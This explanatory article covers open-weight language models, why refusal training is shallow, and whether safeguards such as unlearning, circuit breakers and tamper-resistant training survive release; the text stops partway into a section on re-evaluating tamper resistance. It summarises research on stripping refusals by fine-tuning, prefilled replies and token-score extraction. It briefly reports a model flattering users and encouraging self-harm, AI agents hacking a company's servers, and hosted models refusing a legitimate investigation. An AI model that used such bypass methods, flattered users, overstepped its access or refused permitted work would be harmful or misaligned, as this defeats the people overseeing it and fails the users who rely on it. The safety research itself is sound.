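# Open-weight language models and the choice between removing dangerous knowledge and training models to refuse

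## What open weights, logits and refusals are

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights are the trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Meta helped popularise open-weight models with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to them with R1 in early 2025. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, OpenAI and Google now publish their own families of open-weight models but keep their most capable systems on private servers. People can use these hosted models through the developer's app or programming interface but can't download them.

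Developers of both open-weight and hosted models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The developer of a hosted model can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. Publishing the weights removes most of this added protection and lets other people alter the model's refusals. Whether a safeguard added before release still works afterwards depends on what the weights contain and how it got there.

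### Weights and tokens

A large language model is a neural network, made of small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and passes the result on. The weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. Some models' names include the parameter count: Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, that is a 2.8-terabyte file, so only people who can buy or rent enough hardware can run it. Many open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop.

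Such a file contains numbers rather than sentences. Much of what the model has learned is stored in them, but not as entries that a developer could look up and delete.

The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but words in other languages are split more. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a given text. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a likely next token, and once it has been added, "Darwin" is even more likely.

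### Logits and the softmax formula

The network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last step gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

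where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose the text so far is "She poured milk over her", and suppose the vocabulary has only three words: "cereal" with a score of 8, "oatmeal" with 5 and "keyboard" with 1. Raising e to each score gives about 2,981, 148 and 2.7, which sum to about 3,132. Dividing each by the sum gives 95.2% for "cereal", 4.7% for "oatmeal" and 0.1% for "keyboard".

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a gap of 3 always makes one word about twenty times as likely as the other. Softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so "keyboard" stays possible however low its score.

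Always picking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text, so the software usually picks at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as dividing every logit by a chosen number before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the three breakfast words have probabilities of 79.8%, 17.8% and 2.4%, a more even spread from the same weights.

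### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer has the network predict each next token in a large body of writing, much of it scraped from the web. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. After each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. In the breakfast example, the penalty is 0.05 if the next word was "cereal", 3.05 if it was "oatmeal" and 7.05 if it was "keyboard". The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

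A language model acquires knowledge as a by-product of being trained to predict text. For example, it can better predict the end of "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" if its weights encode the name Virginia Woolf. The training procedure doesn't separate literary facts from chemistry, virology or how to break into computers, so the weights tend to encode whatever helps predict the text.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on GPT. When researchers asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

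Post-training, the later stages of training, fixes this. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. Next, in preference alignment, the developer trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, to make the better response more likely and the other less likely. Many developers add a stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as math problems.

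Models learn to refuse through instruction tuning and preference training. Jurafsky and Martin's instruction-tuning example pairs a request for ways to obtain someone's social security number with an apology and a short explanation that doing so is illegal. In their preference example, a user asks about embezzling money, and the better response declines while the worse one starts to give advice. After training on enough such examples, the model gives high scores to the tokens that begin a polite refusal whenever a request resembles the harmful ones. A refusal is therefore ordinary output, generated one token at a time, and no separate mechanism blocks the answer. Training a model to refuse can leave the dangerous knowledge in place.

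Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Instruction tuning is one kind, and adapting a published model to a hospital's paperwork is another. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike prompting. A model can also pick up a new task from examples in a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning, but what it learns this way doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

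### Four levels of access

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from systems that a company reserves for its own staff to releases that include weights, data and code. Four points on this spectrum matter most here.

| What the user has | What the developer can still see | What it can still change | What it can still withdraw |
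|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Prompts and replies passing through its servers | The model, its instructions and its filters | The user's account, or the model |
| Chat plus token probabilities | The same | The same, and how many probabilities it shows | The same, or the probabilities alone |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, and the user's training examples | The same, and the rules on what users may train | The same, and the fine-tuned version |
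| Full weights | Nothing, unless users report back | Only its own future releases | Nothing that people have already copied |

Specialists call chat-only access black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, compares testing a model this way to crash-testing a car, and says an auditor with the weights could also inspect every component. A developer that offers only chat access keeps some control over how its model is used. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found uses of its Claude models that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts involved, and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because every request went through its own systems.

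Some programming interfaces also show token probabilities. The one described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) returned the log probability of each token in the reply, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position and their log probabilities. Someone with only chat access would have to repeat the breakfast prompt more than a thousand times, on average, to see "keyboard" once, but someone who can see the token's probability needs to run the prompt only once to learn how unlikely it is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends giving outside evaluators such access partly because it lets them estimate rare behaviour directly.

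Developers have become warier of showing these numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that token scores could reveal a small part of a hosted model's weights, and OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in response. According to OpenAI's programming guide, *Using GPT-6*, token probabilities are unavailable when a model is in reasoning mode, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be turned off, so its customers cannot get them.

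With hosted fine-tuning, the user uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of its model on its own machines. The user can use the customised model but does not receive its weights. The developer can inspect the examples, test the result or end the arrangement. OpenAI is now ending its self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

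Access to the full weights includes everything in the levels below. Someone who has them can read the logit of every token, watch the network's internal activity, fine-tune without asking and keep no record of any of it. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user can trivially switch it off. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, CBS News found more than 8,000 entries under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for models whose refusals someone has removed.

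Some control remains after a model's weights are released, because many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and that company can filter and monitor use just as the original developer would. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". They still work for users who choose a host that applies them, but someone intent on harm has every reason to avoid such hosts.

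### Open weights and open source

News reports often use "open source" for any model that people can download. The stricter meaning usually refers to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which requires developers to share the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and a full description of all the training data. The description must include where the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, so that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to share the raw data itself, since some of it may be impossible to share legally. Users must also be free to run the system for any purpose without asking permission.

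Most open-weight releases do not meet this definition, which matters when a developer says it kept dangerous material out of the training data. With only the weights, outsiders can test what the model knows but cannot check what the developer removed. A release that met the full definition would let them read the filtering code. It would also include a description of what was removed, which is useful to a safety researcher and possibly to someone who wants to put it back.

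### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked sites to take the old one down, but it would have had no reliable way to reach the copies already on other people's machines.

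The same difference appears when a company retires a model. GPT-5, a hosted model also from August 2025, is due to shut down for ordinary customers on December 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's published schedule, along with its fine-tuned versions. Copies of gpt-oss-120b will keep working for as long as anybody keeps them. Many users like this because no company can take away a tool they depend on. But any safeguard in the file also has to withstand every method of attack that people invent later, without an update.

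Once a model's weights are released, its developer cannot recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where nobody is monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the margin of safety for such models has to be set differently, since they lack most of the protections available to a hosted service.

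That makes decisions before release more important, and a developer can intervene at two main points. It can train the model to refuse during post-training, which is comparatively quick and easy to adjust but changes the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Or it can filter the pretraining data so that the model is never trained on the harmful material. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

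## Why a refusal hides knowledge without deleting it

Researchers have studied what refusal training changes by comparing models' next-token probabilities and internal activity before and after it. They mostly find a large change in how replies to harmful requests begin and a much smaller one in what the model has learned.

### How far into a reply the change goes

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. Each comes in a base version, which has only been through pretraining, and a chat version, which its developer trained to refuse. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma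 began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then tried such openings on the base versions, which had not been trained to be safe. Without a supplied opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model finish it, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had learned from ordinary text that such an apology leads to a refusal. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

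To find out whether the developers' training had worked this way, the researchers measured how far the two versions' predictions differed at each position of a harmful answer. They used a quantity called KL divergence. If the chat version gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the base version gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, the divergence is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

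The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, and the base version gives "Sure" a probability of 70% and "Sorry" 30%. If training changes these to 1% and 99%, the divergence at that token is 1.14. If the two versions agree on every later token, the divergence is zero from there on. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

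Such a small change can still make a harmful reply very rare, because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of starting a harmful answer and a 0.2 probability of completing one it has started, so the full answer has a probability of 0.1. If training cuts the probability of starting to 0.0001, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.00002, but the model is still just as likely to complete an answer it has started. Qi and colleagues found this weakness in practice. When they gave chat versions longer and longer openings of harmful answers to continue, the rate of harmful completions climbed quickly from near zero to more than half.

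A little more training also undoes the refusal. After six steps of training on harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. These models are old and small by current standards, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow refusal as a known trait of current models.

### Why training stops at the opening words

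Qi and colleagues give two reasons why refusal training mainly changes the start of a reply. First, the refusals people write as training examples begin with the first word, rather than partway through a harmful answer. Second, preference training often scores replies that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a reply that starts badly, so the training has little to penalise later in the reply.

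Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason from the mathematics of training. For each token in a training example, the push on that token's score equals one minus the probability the model already gave it, so a token at 2% gets a push of 0.98 and a token at 95% gets 0.05. After "I cannot", a base model can already predict much of the rest of a refusal, so training on the later words changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of those probabilities, which governs how far a training step can move them, stays below C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores. With ε at 0.01, the bound is about 0.14C.

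Real models meet that condition only loosely. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5, not close to 1. That is still high for ordinary prose, where many different words would fit, so it supports a weaker version of the argument. Harmful answers showed the same rise, which helps explain why a model that has started to help tends to continue.

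### What deeper training achieved

Qi and colleagues also tried to extend refusal further into the reply. They trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off partway and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its normal behaviour. The table shows how often each kind of test ended in a harmful answer.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
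| Reply already 5 tokens into a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already 40 tokens into a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial prompts from an automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On everyday requests, the model's win rate against an older reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But adversarial prompts still worked about half as often as before, and further training on harmful examples could still undo the refusals, though less completely in several cases. For open-weight models, that remaining weakness matters most, and researchers have since built hardened safeguards meant to fix it.

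Newer methods suppress unsafe text further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged training schedule and found that suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with standard preference training, averaged over three models.

Stronger refusal can also make a model less useful. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse using example replies, examples with written reasoning, or preference pairs. On 420 harmful prompts, some of them disguised, the Llama 3.1 8B base model complied with 65.5%. The example-trained version complied with 34.3%, the reasoning version with 6.7% and the preference version with 1.2%. The preference version still complied with 21.8% of a larger set of adversarial prompts. It also refused 34.4% of a set of harmless requests that only looked risky, compared with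 6.0% for the base model. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods produced refusal that was spread widely through the network, preserved the model's abilities and was easy to correct.

### What stays in the weights

These measurements all concern output, but other researchers have looked for the suppressed material inside the network. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, less toxic. Its score on an automated toxicity test fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights barely changed. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words were intact, and the rest of the network had learned to avoid activating them. Lee and colleagues could easily reactivate them. Toxic language is very different from weapons knowledge, but the experiment showed early on that training can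 suppress a behaviour while leaving the mechanism that produces it in place.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a similar method to map where a model holds facts. They gave the model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They copied pieces of the internal activity from the true case into the false one and noted which pieces flipped the model's answer from "false" to "true". For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Internal activity copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one. Copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had added something new. The internal signal that goes with refusing had also changed.

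Researchers also tried to locate that signal in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) by copying groups of weights from models that refuse into versions that don't. Copying the layers that process each token separately restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. But the effects were not additive, and copying more layers sometimes reduced refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions against concluding from localised refusal that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

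Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tried to read refused answers from models' internal states. They asked three small open-weight models questions that the models tended to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation, then bypassed the refusals and recorded a number for each. Next, they gave the models a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation, and recorded the internal state. To read the answer from that state, they used a linear probe, one of the simplest tools for this, which multiplies each number in the state by a fitted weight and adds up the results. They fitted the probes on some cases and tested them on others.

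The probes often recovered an answer the model had refused to give, using a sentence that had not asked for it. For the average IQ of a country, correlations between the probe's prediction and the model's own answer exceeded 0.8, so the probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation. For occupations, the largest model's correlations were around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some, while the two smaller models' were lower. Probes fitted on base models sometimes also worked on the chat versions, so post-training had left some of this information in much the same form. The probes' predictions also matched the models' choices when the researchers asked the models to compare two occupations.

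Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes predicted what a model would say, which is not always knowledge. There is no correct figure for the average IQ of an occupation, for example, and many of the answers are stereotypes. The researchers tested only questions with numerical answers, and their probes did much worse on political figures and invented names. A chemical procedure has many steps that must all be right, and their experiment doesn't show how much of one a probe could recover.

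The scores that a model gives each possible next token can also reveal what it refuses to write. *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that a refused answer often remains among a model's lower-ranked continuations, where someone with access to the scores may be able to expose it. The researchers urged "utmost caution" about releasing models openly, arguing that once a model has learned harmful content, someone can extract it. They suggested that removing the knowledge altogether, by cleaning the training data or by unlearning, may be safest. This is an early form of the argument for data filtering, but they did not train a model on cleaned data. They also assumed that the models knew the true answers, and judged each reply on its relevance, completeness and clarity.

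### Refusals stripped from released models

By 2026, removing refusals took no expertise. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes tests of altered models that the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice ran in May. The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with a downloadable tool and ordinary hardware. Altered models then responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

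Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, ran a larger comparison, covered in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. It put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models and scored how consistently they refused. Open-weight and hosted models scored similarly in the form their developers released. Every model with its refusals removed failed, and Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. The score measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using these models.

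Estimates of how many such models exist vary with what people count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 on Hugging Face, out of more than 700,000 language models there. In late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 entries advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most careful breakdown, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. Of the 12,360 entries it lists, only 3,471 are original altered models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and the rest are merged models and harmful datasets. Because the counting methods differ, these totals can't be compared to measure growth. Within its own data, though, 10a Labs found that new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the automated tool came out. At that pace, the total number of originals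 would have passed 6,000 by December 2026.

The copies also make the models hard to take down, because removing one entry leaves versions under other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts had made 52% of all the compressed copies. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used uncensored models. It judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve malicious or legitimate purposes.

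Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, objected to treating every model stripped of its refusals as harmful. He told CBS News that refusals can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, the company's investigators used Chinese open-weight models because leading hosted models had misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help.

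### What a hosted service can do

A hosted service can partly defend itself by limiting the scores it shows. When Zhang and colleagues could see only the five highest scores at each step, the basic form of their method worked on 4 of 50 questions for Llama 2 70B, but on 38 of 50 for two of OpenAI's hosted models.

A service that monitors accounts, as Anthropic does, can screen single requests and also spot patterns across many conversations. A request that looks innocent alone may look suspicious alongside earlier ones from the same account.

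Developers can also protect a model's refusals when customers fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues designed a training method that keeps the first few tokens of a reply close to what the original model would produce. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, while with their method it reached only 4.6%. The models still learned ordinary tasks about as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. But this protection works only if the developer runs the training, because someone with the weights can use the ordinary method instead.

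Finally, a developer that hosts its own model can patch it. By 2023, Zhang and colleagues had noticed that well-known prompts for getting past refusals no longer worked because providers had updated their models. The security company Mindgard found prompts that made Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 give instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, according to CBS News. Mindgard told Moonshot and had not heard back, but a patch would not have reached copies people had already downloaded.

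These controls don't make hosted models safe. Nguyen and colleagues point to cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026 in which intruders used role play or persistent rewording to get past the refusals of hosted models, including Claude Code. Hosting also doesn't help if the host doesn't want to restrict the model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that rents out open-weight models with their refusals already removed, for security testing. Customers can add their own guardrails, and the company did not yet have robust identity checks.

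### Does removing beat hiding?

The argument for data filtering is that removing dangerous knowledge works better than hiding it. Research on refusals supports the claim that hiding fails once a model's weights are public. The evidence comes from token probabilities, internal states and models whose refusals have been stripped out, and anyone with a suitable computer can now confirm that hiding fails in practice.

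It is less clear how much dangerous knowledge the refusals were hiding. Du and colleagues tested facts about cities, Shrivastava and Holtzman tested mostly contested social judgements, and Tech Against Terrorism measured compliance. A small model without refusals may answer a question about a toxin fluently and get it wrong. To learn whether removing a model's refusals gives anyone a dangerous ability, researchers have to check whether its answers are correct and whether they go beyond what a search engine offers.

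None of these studies tested whether removing dangerous knowledge works. Zhang and colleagues reasonably inferred that nobody can extract what a model never learned. But they also noted that a model can assemble harmful content from scattered fragments, so deleting the explicit documents may leave enough to rebuild the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that recent evidence, which comes from experiments with filtered models, "suggests" filtering can prevent misuse more robustly, and it calls safeguards for open-weight models immature overall.

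Filtering would not make refusals unnecessary either. OpenAI filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models, and Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this approach could leave models "naive", unable to notice when someone is using them for malicious purposes. Many harmful requests also require no rare knowledge. Tech Against Terrorism asked a version of Falcon3-7B with its refusals removed about setting up a fake charity for a terrorist organisation, and the model offered 12 tactics. The original model had refused to make the charity look legitimate. Information on how charities work is all over the web and no developer would filter it out, so refusal is the only safeguard in the weights against a request like that.

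## Attempts to make safeguards survive after release

A developer can train a model on unfiltered data and then change its weights so that tampering cannot easily undo the safeguard. This is a middle option between training the model to refuse and never teaching it dangerous knowledge. It appeals to developers that have already pretrained a model, because they don't have to pretrain again. Researchers have tried unlearning, which aims to erase the knowledge; circuit breaking, which disrupts the network's internal activity when harmful content comes up; and tamper-resistant training, which simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them.

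### Unlearning and the WMDP test

Anyone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge needs a way to measure how much is left. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this research uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%.

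WMDP asks about neighbouring knowledge, such as research that makes pathogens more transmissible, because publishing questions about actual weapons would help attackers. To check that these questions are a good proxy, the researchers withheld 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

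The same paper introduced an unlearning method that later work calls RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It uses a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text, and it works on the network's internal state, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces while reading. Training minimises

L = ‖h(x) − t‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

where x is hazardous text, y is ordinary text, h is the internal state of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. The first term drags the state for hazardous text towards a target t that is useless for answering questions. The second keeps the state for ordinary text where it was, and α sets the balance. In an early version, t was the original state shifted from "expert" towards "novice", using the difference between prompts that told the model it was one or the other. In the form that later papers use,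 the shift is towards a random direction.

The early version lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test called MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method also removed much introductory virology and computer security knowledge, which the researchers had wanted to keep. Linear probes, the tool that Shrivastava and Holtzman used to recover refused answers, did little better than guessing on the unlearned models. On two sample questions, an automated search for adversarial prompts got the original Yi-34B model to answer within 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

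Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models and tested it with probes and prompts. It does much worse against someone who can change the weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3 8B, which lowered the model's biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%. Fine-tuning attacks raised the score back to 64.9%, averaged over 26 attacks. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to weapons restored most of what RMU had removed. The experimenters also recovered the full biosecurity score by editing the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights.

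### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a safeguard would last if it made a model behave exactly as though it lacked the dangerous knowledge, with Korean standing in for that knowledge. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost matched on both languages, so that, judging by its answers, it had forgotten Korean.

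The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The bilingual model picked up Korean much faster than the model that had never seen it, because imitation had changed its output but left enough Korean in its weights to give it a head start. Unlearning methods that adjust outputs have the same weakness, because training can stop as soon as the answers look right, even if much of the old structure remains. The survey adds that NPO (negative preference optimisation), a popular method, leaves a model at a sharp minimum of its training loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to bring the knowledge back.

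Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random initial weights to imitate the English-only model's outputs, a method called distillation. The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied, so distillation had passed on the behaviour without the leftover knowledge.

In practice no developer has a perfectly ignorant model to copy, so the researchers used three standard methods, including RMU, to unlearn Korean from the bilingual model, then distilled each result into an untrained network. The distilled models resisted relearning Korean much better than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The approach also worked for removing multiplication and division, though less well when the initial unlearning was poor.

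Distilling into a blank network costs a great deal of computing, so they devised a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ stands for the unlearned model's weights, N for random noise and β for the strength of the noise. With α near zero the weights barely change, and with α and β both at 1 the model is blank. The developer then repairs the damaged model by distillation. More damage made the model more resistant but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% as much computing, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

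Those figures come from languages and arithmetic, which are far easier to separate from a model's other abilities than virology is from the rest of biology. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma 2 2B, UNDO made relearning harder but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, a trade-off that other methods matched. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text, an amount equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Unlearning first would add little cost for the many developers who already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Other developers would have to spend 60% of the cost of a training run, which is a lot for a safeguard.

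### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking also works on internal states, but it targets the production of harmful answers rather than a body of facts. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced its main form, representation rerouting. The developer feeds the model harmful text and trains it so that its internal state points at right angles to the original model's state for the same text. This means reducing the cosine similarity between the two states to 0, where 1 would mean they point the same way. A separate part of the training preserves states for harmless text and for refusals. If the model fails to refuse and begins a harmful answer, it should therefore be unable to continue coherently.

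Rerouting addresses the weakness in ordinary refusal training, which mostly changes the first few words of a reply. The paper also compares rerouting with a monitor that detects harmful internal states and halts the reply. The user of an open-weight model could delete the monitor, whereas rerouting is part of the weights.

Circuit breaking, also called rerouting, is trained into a model's weights, but fine-tuning can still undo it. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a rerouted Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmful data in five ways. It then gave harmful answers to 84.8% of test prompts on average, compared with 72.5% for a version that had only its ordinary refusal training before the same fine-tuning. Before the tampering, the rerouted model had resisted adversarial prompts with very little loss of conversational quality. Researchers have since added circuit breaking to models trained on filtered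 data.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, called TAR for tampering attack resistance, rehearses the attack. It looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

In the first part, attack(θ) is the model after someone has fine-tuned it to remove the safeguard, L_TR is a penalty for how unsafe that attacked model is, and E is an average over many kinds of attack. The second part, L_retain, penalises any loss of ordinary ability. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. Without the second part, the easiest solution would be to fill the weights with noise, which no attacker could undo but which would make the model useless.

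In each round of training, TAR copies the model and runs a 64-step attack on the copy. It then works out which change to the original model's weights would have made the attacked copy safer, and applies that change. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps, so TAR approximates it by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

How well the safeguards lasted depended heavily on the training objective. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, it learned to make the error spike for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over many tokens, and this worked throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used preference training.

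In the refusal experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR gave harmful answers to an average of 63.9% of test prompts after five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, also fell by 1.7 points from about 8.1, a large loss of quality.

The results for dangerous knowledge looked much better. Averaged over 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the biosecurity score was 35.2%, about half that of the undefended model. General knowledge scores fell by 10.6 points on average across the three subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that strong tamper resistance might be possible.

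### How much of the protection depended on the test

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined the knowledge version of TAR, using the biosecurity model that TAR's developers had released. They left out the refusal version because its reported benefit was marginal.

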